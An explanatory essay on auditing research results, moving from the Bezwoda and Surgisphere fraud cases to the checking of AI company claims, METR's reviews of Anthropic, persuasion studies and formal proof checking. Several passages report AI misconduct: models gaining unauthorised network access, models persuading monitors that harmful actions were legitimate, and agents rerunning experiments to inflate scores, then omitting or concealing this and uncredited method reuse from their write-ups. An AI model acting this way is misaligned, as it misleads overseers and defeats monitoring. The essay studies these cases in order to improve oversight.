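In the 1990s many cancer specialists believed that much larger doses of chemotherapy would save more women with breast cancer. Such doses destroy the bone marrow, so doctors collected some of the patient's marrow or stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. The treatment was gruelling and sometimes fatal. Tens of thousands of American women had it, most of them outside randomised trials, because early studies without proper control groups had looked promising.

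In May 1999 researchers presented several randomised trials at the annual meeting of American cancer specialists. Most found no survival advantage. Only Werner Bezwoda of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg reported a clear advantage, among 154 women at high risk of relapse. American researchers hoped to repeat his regimen in a large trial, but first sent a team to examine his records in January 2000.

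The team, led by Raymond Weiss, reported in *The Lancet* that it had received records for only 58 patients, all from the high-dose group. The records often disagreed with what Bezwoda had presented. The auditors saw no signed consent forms, and the university's ethics committee had no record of approving the treatment. Bezwoda admitted misdescribing the control group's treatment, and he lost his post.

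A second audit examined his 1995 paper, an early randomised trial that favoured high doses for women whose cancer had already spread. The auditors searched more than 15,000 sets of medical records and found records for 61 of the 90 patients. Only 27 had records complete enough to show whether they qualified for the trial, and 18 of those did not. The journal retracted the paper in 2001.

The evidence that high-dose chemotherapy fails came from the other trials, not from these audits. The audits removed the main result that a hopeful doctor could cite against those trials. An audit in 1995 would have helped far more, since many women had the treatment between then and the actual audits. But Bezwoda was not seeking drug approval, so no regulator had a reason to visit. He was caught because other researchers were about to spend money and put patients at risk based on his findings.

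### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 hospital patients with Covid-19, based on a database owned by Surgisphere, a small American company. The company said it had collected the records electronically from 671 hospitals on six continents. Among patients who took hydroxychloroquine alone, 18.0% died, compared with 9.3% of those who took neither it nor its close relative chloroquine. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the study put the increase in the risk of death at about a third. Within days the World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its own international trial.

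Other researchers soon noticed oddities, including a count of 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the official total was 67. Surgisphere blamed a hospital that it had assigned to the wrong continent. More than 100 scientists signed an open letter asking for the data. Three of the paper's four authors had never held the full dataset, and they arranged for an outside institute to examine it. Surgisphere refused to hand it over, citing confidentiality and its agreements with hospitals. The three authors retracted the paper on 4 June, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere study the same day.

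Surgisphere's founder, the paper's fourth author, would not let anyone check the data, and the other three then said they could no longer vouch for it. The burden of proof was rightly on the authors, so nobody had to show that the data had been invented. The retraction took 13 days, compared with six years for Bezwoda's paper.

The study's advice not to use hydroxychloroquine turned out to be sound, but its database is still worthless as evidence. The RECOVERY trial found no benefit from the drug, but death rates with and without it differed by only about 8% in relative terms, which could easily be chance.

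The WHO's pause is easier to defend than the publication. It protected patients in case the drug was killing them, and it delayed the trial by little more than a week before the arm resumed on 3 June. An unaudited result can justify a minor, reversible precaution while someone checks it, but it would have been a poor reason to end the arm for good.

### What records an AI result leaves behind

The two cases differed mainly in how far the auditors got, and an AI company's result could go either way.

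| | Bezwoda | Surgisphere | AI company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Incomplete hospital charts | Never produced | Computer logs, if the company kept them |
| Access | Partial | Refused | Mostly up to the company |
| Competence | Cancer researchers | Outside research institute | Few qualified people |
| Independence | Team planning its own trial | Institute chosen by co-authors | Often chosen or paid by the company |

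In some ways a simulation is easier to audit than a trial, because anyone with the right model and data can rerun it overnight, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. To check the Alzheimer's file from the opening example, the FDA would want a log of every simulation the company ran, including those it discarded. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking good in each of 40 independent simulations, the chance of at least one success is 64%. Drug companies have to register most trials publicly at around the time they start, so outsiders can notice when one isn't reported, but no comparable rule covers simulations.

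The FDA would also need to know what was in the model's training data. Companies often test a model by having it predict the results of old trials. If those results were in the training data, good predictions may show only that the model memorized the answers.

Auditors need the same version of the model and the same settings to rerun the simulation, and that version may no longer be available because developers regularly update or retire their models. Even an exact match would show only that the company reported the output honestly, because a simulation built on wrong biology would reproduce the same wrong answer.

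Logs can also be incomplete when nobody is hiding anything. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic searched for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, which found three incidents. The scan missed one set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering files requested by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. They found a fourth incident in that set.

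Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first-stage scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. People could not have read that many, but using Claude meant relying on it to detect misconduct by Claude models. A random check by humans would help less here than in a hospital because the incidents are rare. If people read 3,000 of the flagged transcripts and found no misconduct, about 9,000 of the rest could still contain it.

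### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its models, with some passages removed. The August 2026 report concluded that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they saw more than the public did but did not inspect the underlying data, as an auditor visiting a hospital would. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing, and they write that they did not change any conclusions while Anthropic was checking it.

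The internal version included examples of past worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, after reading these examples the reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public text suggested, and saw more risk in two of the ways that models might sabotage safety research. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld.

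Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or training, and they were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a high risk. For example, according to 春夏冬, Anthropic used a test of how well models conceal their actions to judge whether they could evade monitoring. The test missed tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, which models later used in real incidents. If Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" whether or not the risk was low, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the report adds little to what people already know about the models' limits.

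An earlier review found an error of the kind that FDA inspectors look for. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, citing an internal survey on how people used them. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative, in a survey that was already too small and too coarse to show much. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

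METR's access has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 reports that the six-member team can see almost everything except customer data, legally privileged material and the models' internal design. Anthropic can no longer block publication, but it can still demand the removal of certain kinds of information and has the final say on what counts as such information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

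The first results came out in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But after seeing extensive non-public data, they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. But readers can't weigh the redacted evidence themselves, and METR acknowledges that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Giving the auditor wider access has therefore left the public relying more on its judgement and independence.

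### Who should choose and pay the verifier

Several American states are trying to turn this kind of checking into a regulated profession. An independent verification organisation would be a licensed group of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws so far. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. California created an official designation for verifiers in September 2026, but does not require anyone to hire one. A bill in Congress would require very large developers to be assessed every six months.

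Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that a verifier who sees only what the developer chooses to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They propose that verifiers write down what evidence they need before testing begins, and that a neutral authority make binding decisions when a company objects. A verifier could also report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company would gain nothing by withholding records. Surgisphere's co-authors reached a similar conclusion about their evidence without such a system.

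The most familiar objection is about who pays the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Risky mortgage securities ended up with the safest ratings. AI companies now mostly choose their own evaluators, and some pay them. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic is directly funding evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither kind of funding exists yet.

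Industry funding doesn't necessarily make audits unreliable. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, but they cannot take a rejected drug to a rival agency. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar system for AI, in which companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund and its administrator would pick the verifier. They would also bar verifiers from selling advice to the companies they check. Companies could then no longer shop around for a lenient verdict, the practice that caused most of the harm in the ratings case.

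A pooled fund would do less to address personal ties. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and company employees. Gyges also argues that about 35 people cannot monitor a company with thousands of employees, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement. The post is a polemic and offers no example of METR softening a finding, and METR's published criticisms make it hard to believe that it just approves whatever Anthropic writes. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas the FDA can inspect a hospital that doesn't want it there.

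Even a well-funded verifier with legal powers might not check what the FDA needs to know. Most of the American laws and bills focus on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier examined. If the Alzheimer's company had built its simulations on a model that passed an audit for catastrophic risks, the FDA would still not know whether the virtual patients resembled real ones or how many simulations the company had discarded.

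## Why a convincing AI result can be weak evidence

Suppose auditors check the Alzheimer's company's logs and confirm that every simulation ran as described and that the company reported the output honestly. A reviewer who finds the file convincing still needs to know how often the same AI system would produce an equally convincing file for a drug that does nothing.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, build a general account of AI and false positives around this question. They write T for "the claim is true" and C for "the result looks convincing". The likelihood ratio is then

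P(C | T) / P(C | not T)

The strength of a convincing result as evidence depends on the share of true claims that look convincing, divided by the share of false claims that do. If competent people present the true claims, the first share is usually close to 1. The second could be almost anything, so the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how often false claims look convincing.

A detailed and polished false result used to take a lot of work to make, so a convincing result was unlikely to appear if the claim was false. Generative AI makes producing one much less work. Developers train language models to produce the kind of text people write, and then often train them further to give answers that people rate highly. Unless developers also build in some way of checking the answers, this process doesn't reward true answers over plausible false ones. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore regard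 "hallucinations", a model's confident false statements, as normal operation rather than a malfunction.

In a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, blinded reviewers mistook 32% of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. Even if the reviewers had recognised every genuine abstract, they would have been only about three times as likely to call a genuine abstract real as one written by ChatGPT. However, the experiment tested whether reviewers could tell who wrote an abstract, and abstracts written by humans can also be false.

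### Showing the best of twenty attempts

In Kamitani and Shirakawa's main example, a convincing result appears 90% of the time when the claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 45. By Bayes's rule, such a result raises the probability of a claim from 10% to 83%.

Now suppose the company runs the system 20 times, with different prompts or settings, and submits only the best result. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one attempt looks convincing is

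1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.7, and the claim now has only a 23% chance of being true. Twenty attempts would also make a convincing result almost certain if the claim were true, but that raises the ratio only to 3 and the probability to 25%. The table leaves out this effect and keeps the top number at 90%.

| Attempts | False claims with at least one convincing result | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
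|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45 | 83% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.4 | 51% |
| 20 | 33% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 35 | 51% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 100 | 87% | 1.04 | 10% |

The reviewer could be looking at the same file in every row. After 100 attempts, that file is practically worthless as evidence, and an AI system can make 100 attempts overnight. This can happen without any dishonesty. A scientist who dislikes an answer, rewords the prompt and keeps the better answer has already made two attempts, and probably wouldn't think to report the first.

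The "phantom evidence" of the title is the gap between how strong the evidence feels and how strong it is. A detailed result feels like strong evidence because it seems to be one of a huge number of things the system could have produced. A reader who imagines a million equally likely possibilities would put the chance of hitting the right one by luck at one in a million, and the likelihood ratio at 900,000. But generators mostly produce a small number of typical, plausible outputs. In the example, one false result in 50 looks convincing before any selection, so the reader has overestimated the ratio by a factor of 20,000. Selecting from the 20 attempts multiplies that error by about another 17.

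Kamitani and Shirakawa compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Spectators were impressed that he stopped at the right number out of all those he could have tapped, but he was reading the questioner's body language. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the million in the example is arbitrary, because it depends on what the reader takes for granted. The 33% doesn't depend on the reader, so it is more useful.

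### Why polishing a result adds no evidence

The company might respond to doubts by improving the file, with clearer figures, a longer account of the mechanism and a more detailed simulation. Kamitani and Shirakawa use a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, to argue that this can't help. Information about whether the drug works enters through the original measurements, such as lab tests on cells. The system turns the measurements into a file, and the reviewer reads the file and reaches a judgement. If each step depends only on the one before it, then

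information in the measurements ≥ information in the file ≥ information in the judgement

where "information" means information about whether the drug works. Good presentation can stop information from being lost along the way, as when a graph reveals a pattern that was hard to see in a table. But it can't add any that the measurements didn't contain. Neither can a second AI system that grades the file without seeing anything else.

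The theorem applies only if no other information enters between the measurements and the prediction, which is a strong condition. A model trained on thousands of papers about Alzheimer's disease may add useful knowledge that wasn't in the company's measurements, and so improve its prediction. But if the reviewer's prior already reflects those papers, the reviewer shouldn't count them again.

Kamitani and Shirakawa work through a case from their own field, in which researchers record a person's brain activity and use AI to reconstruct the picture the person was looking at. The image generator fills in realistic detail even when the brain data contribute very little. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, realism has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Seeing a realistic image would then raise the probability that a reconstruction is genuine from 10% to about 10.5%.

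Suppose the researchers instead use each reconstruction to pick out the original picture from 100 candidates. If a genuine reconstruction succeeds 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, the ratio is 90, and the same prior rises to 91%. The evidence is stronger because spurious images usually fail this test, even though the images are no better than before.

Those percentages are illustrative, but a reanalysis of another team's published study, by a group that included Kamitani and Shirakawa, shows that identification tests can mislead too. The reanalysis produced reconstructions that differed substantially from the original pictures. They still matched the right picture, out of two, about 75% of the time when the test compared the image features used to build them. They did little better than chance on an independent measure, the correlation between pixels, so the 75% score mainly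 reflected the test's reuse of the method's own features.

### Measuring how often false results convince

Because so much depends on P(C | not T), the probability of a convincing result when the claim is false, Kamitani and Shirakawa want researchers to measure it with negative controls. A negative control runs the same procedure on a case where the claim is known to be false. Researchers might shuffle the labels on the data, or disable the part of the system that is supposed to produce the result. The frequency of convincing results in these runs is an estimate of P(C | not T). The placebo group in a drug trial is a familiar example of a negative control.

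The FDA could try this with the Alzheimer's company. It would choose 200 compounds that had failed efficacy trials, check that the results were not in the model's training data, and have the company prepare a file on each. Reviewers would judge the files without knowing which compounds had failed. If 120 of the 200 convinced them, the bottom number would be 60%, the same as the figure made up for this company at the start. The company's file would then be nearly worthless as evidence.

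If none of the 200 convinced them, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. If 90% of drugs that work would get a convincing file, the ratio would then be at least 60, compared with 36 for a good clinical trial. So a negative control could also vindicate an AI system. But the result would apply only to drugs like those in the test, and no drug has ever succeeded against this drug's target. The 90% would also be a guess, which matters because a system that never produced a convincing file for any drug would score zero out of 200 too.

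The control also has to include the selection. If the company made 20 attempts for its own drug but only one for each failed compound, the control in the earlier example would give 2% when the relevant figure was 33%. Kamitani and Shirakawa also warn that researchers can't always build a clean control. Sometimes a result has its convincing features because it is true, and researchers can't construct a false version that keeps those features. They then have to rely on several imperfect controls and report which kind of false case each one represents.

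### Assumptions and objections

The calculation for 20 attempts assumes that they are independent. Attempts by one model with similar prompts will often fail in the same way, so 20 of them might be equivalent to only five, in which case the bottom number is about 10% instead of 33%. However, the same correlation makes a collection of successes less impressive. If n results have a correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much evidence as

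n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 successes are worth about nine independent ones, and 1,000 are worth about ten.

Attempts are also hard to count, because it is unclear whether to include abandoned prompts or analyses that someone would have tried had the first one failed. Kamitani and Shirakawa propose that researchers record everything they ran, explain how they chose what to report, and treat any single count as a minimum. They recognise that this could punish honesty, since an author who admits to 20 attempts may do worse in review than a rival who mentions only one. Journals would have to stop holding such admissions against authors.

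The chance that a true claim passes a test isn't always close to 1, especially when the study is small or the test is strict. A test passed by 1% of false claims and 10% of true ones has a respectable likelihood ratio of 10, but it rejects nine out of ten true claims.

One objection is that this is just Bayes's rule. Kamitani and Shirakawa agree about the mathematics and say their contribution is to identify which term AI affects. Another objection is that competent statisticians already measure how often chance produces a good result, for example by shuffling the data and repeating the analysis. Kamitani and Shirakawa reply that such a test can miss the selection, or data leaking into the model, if it repeats only one stage of the work. This is a fair reply, but it means their advice is mostly to apply a known test more thoroughly.

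Software that detects AI-written text would not solve the problem, because it can at best identify the author, and both AI and people can write up true or false results. A result with a likelihood ratio near 1 can still be worth testing. The Alzheimer's file, for example, might be an excellent reason to run a trial, even if it doesn't justify skipping one.

### Experiments on persuasion

If people could tell when a persuasive AI system was wrong, the bottom number would stay low however fluent the system became. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive current systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Their data also show whether accuracy made a difference.

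In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with either an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which. Afterwards they rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

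| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

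The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters mostly because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

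Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion and the feeling of having learned a lot as accurate claims were. The researchers didn't randomly assign the accuracy of claims, so these are only correlations. But if they reflect cause and effect, the feeling of having learned something from an AI system is weak evidence that its facts are right.

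In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI persuasive. They tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also systematically reduced accuracy.

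The finding is about what happens when someone optimises a model to persuade. It doesn't mean that the more persuasive of two models is always less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A drug company would be doing something similar to optimising for persuasion if it tuned its system on past applications and rewarded files like those that won approval, even if nobody there meant to mislead the FDA.

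FDA reviewers have more expertise than online survey participants and spend much longer than 14 minutes on a drug application, but prior knowledge gave only modest protection in the experiments. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue beforehand and 7.0 among those who knew less. Time made a much bigger difference. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A reviewer who returned to a file after a few months might find it less impressive, though participants in these experiments had already changed their answers before the effect faded.

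In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

### Two tests of AI research

Being persuasive is easy in political arguments, since they often have no right answer. Two groups of researchers have examined AI systems' work on scientific questions, where an expert can judge whether the work is good.

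*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

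Both models claimed more than they had achieved. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This is the best-of-twenty problem in a real research project, and the researchers caught it because they had the full record of what the models did.

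A convincing result can also draw on an answer in the model's training data. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably learned about the human method in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of it. Its write-up didn't mention the method, although the model had searched for the method's name while working. Someone with only the write-up could easily have mistaken the result for an independent discovery.

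In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task. They gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and a $3,000 budget for using the model, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission to a leading conference.

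They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most of the technical problems, and the authors found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a handful of signals that might have detected a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

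Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the finished papers hid or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the results contradicted those claims. The papers failed because of poor judgement, and much of the work would have passed an audit of the records alone.

AI reviewers were more lenient than the researchers. A free reviewing tool from Stanford recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. The agents' built-in reviewer found many of the same faults as the researchers. It mostly returned a "weak reject" and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. However, the researchers point out that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the built-in reviewer could recognise a good one.

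Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test than asking the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions. When the NeurIPS conference gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI companies can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. In one disclosed case, a workshop reviewed three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

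Both studies are small and mainly tested models that their developers have since improved on. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. They also disclose that the authors knew they were grading AI work and that some of the research team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The studies are better evidence about what reviewers need to see than about how good AI research will be next year. The warning signs were in the logs in Epoch AI's test and in the choice of data in the other study.

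### Models trained on tasks with checkable answers

This argument may be too pessimistic about newer models. Developers increasingly train them on problems where a program can check the answer, such as code that must pass a set of tests. A model rewarded only for correct answers should become more accurate on these tasks as it becomes more impressive.

Kamitani and Shirakawa accept this when the check is sound or the model can't train against it. They expect it to fail when the checker is itself a model that judges only how the output looks. The generator then learns to produce whatever the checker approves, and approval gradually stops being evidence of anything. Some image generators are trained this way, against a second network that learns to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. In the ideal case, training ends when the second network does no better than chance.

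There is good evidence that training AI on tasks with checkable results works for tasks of that kind. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as the speed of training a small language model. Their own agents were far better at engineering, where a program either runs or doesn't, than at deciding which experiments were worth doing.

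But a model can pass a check without solving the problem, because an automatic score, like any surrogate endpoint, can rise without any real improvement. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The models in Epoch AI's test also had a measurable goal, and they raised their scores by repeating runs until they got lucky.

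Better models could still justify more trust by raising the prior probability that an answer is right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its wrong answers look as good as its right ones. The likelihood ratio of a convincing answer is then 1, so looking convincing is no evidence that it's right, but a reader should still give each answer an 80% chance of being true. The reader can't use that figure to identify the wrong answers, and we know it only because somebody checked a sample of the model's answers.

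A track record like that applies to questions similar to the ones people checked. Developers can test a model's code thousands of times a day and correct it when it fails. The Alzheimer's company can't do this with its prediction that patients will get better, because each test would be a clinical trial.

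## Trusting a result whose reasoning nobody can follow

Mathematicians often rely on proofs they have not followed. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding several famous results in his field and trusted the authors and whoever else had read the papers. He also recalls checking every step of a hard proof as a graduate student, then having nothing to tell his adviser, who wanted to hear the intuition behind it. People can therefore know that a result is correct without understanding it, and many AI results leave them in that position. Depending on what the result claims, a proof checker, an empirical test or the source's track record can sometimes substitute for following the reasoning.

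### How a proof checker works

A computer program can check a formal proof that no human could follow, because it checks each step separately and doesn't depend on an understanding of the overall argument. For example, to prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number, a textbook would write the numbers as 2m and 2n and point out that their sum is 2(m + n). In a formal proof, the author has to define "even" and give a rule for every step, including the one that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n). The program compares each step with its rule and rejects the proof if any step doesn't fit.

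Nobody wants to write a long proof at this level by hand, so people use automated helpers, called tactics, to fill in the steps. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, so Lean, the checker behind most of the recent AI results, requires every tactic to produce a complete proof in the system's basic logic. A small program called the kernel then checks that proof. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but the kernel will reject any false one it produces. Readers have to trust the kernel instead of the person or AI that wrote the proof.

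Checking proofs by machine also removes the problem of showing only the best of many attempts. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts that settled 372 open problems, several of them with Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. If these had been drug simulations, the failures would make the successes much less convincing. But if a checker never passes a false claim, a proof it accepts is valid no matter how many attempts failed.

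Real checkers might have bugs. If a bug let through one random false proof in a billion, a million random attempts would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing a false success. An AI system rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof is a bigger worry, because training could steer it towards the bug. The reference manual for Lean puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, checks that it proves exactly that statement, and can run it through a second checker written by different people.

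A false proof would then have to exploit a bug that both checkers share. More checkers are becoming available. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one that can verify all of Lean's main mathematics library and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the original checker. None of them can check whether the formal statement says what its author meant.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space, is the densest possible packing of equal balls. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data, because it split the problem into thousands of cases that only a computer could work through. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After four years they were 99% certain that the proof was right,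 but they could not certify all the calculations, and an editor told Hales that they had "run out of energy". The journal still published the proof in 2005.

Hales had already started a project to have computers check the whole proof, which he expected to take 20 person-years. The team finished in August 2014, eleven years after he announced the project. Hales, Adams and colleagues describe the work in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017). One group of calculations alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

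Anyone who wants to rely on the result can skip all of that, but has to read the theorem at the end. In ordinary notation, it says that for every set of points at least 2 apart, there is a number c such that, for every r of 1 or more,

number of points within r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

The points are the centres of balls with a radius of 1. The first term on the right corresponds to filling π/√18, or about 74%, of a large sphere. The second allows for balls near the edge, which matter less as r grows. Suppose someone had typed "at least 3 apart" by mistake. The theorem would still be true, since balls with gaps between them take up less space, and the checker would have accepted a proof of it. But it would be much easier to prove, and Kepler's question would still be open. A mathematician can catch that error in a few minutes without reading the proof.

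### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI has made formal proofs much quicker to produce. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis along with a Lean proof, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that, for some number c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest lists. Clever methods might make c smaller, but each extra switch would still multiply the work by a fixed factor.

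In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The "O" hides a constant multiplier. Since log log n grows more slowly than √log n, the exponent is eventually smaller than cn for any fixed c > 0, so the hypothesis is false.

The Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than the paper's, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. That exponent also drops below cn eventually, so the hypothesis fails either way. But the kernel checked a slightly different theorem from the one in the paper, and somebody had to notice this and work out that it didn't matter. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes checking the derivation and interpreting the definitions as separate jobs.

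Definitions can go wrong more seriously than that. If the formal definition of an algorithm let a machine look up the answer to any 3-SAT puzzle in one step, a fast algorithm would be trivial, and Lean would accept the proof. Both companies' Lean proofs count steps on a simplified theoretical machine, while their papers give running times for something closer to an ordinary computer. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, had connected the two machine models for both companies by 6 November. Toledo acknowledges that Claude agents wrote this connection and that some of its steps are in prose. He also writes that whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook's is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

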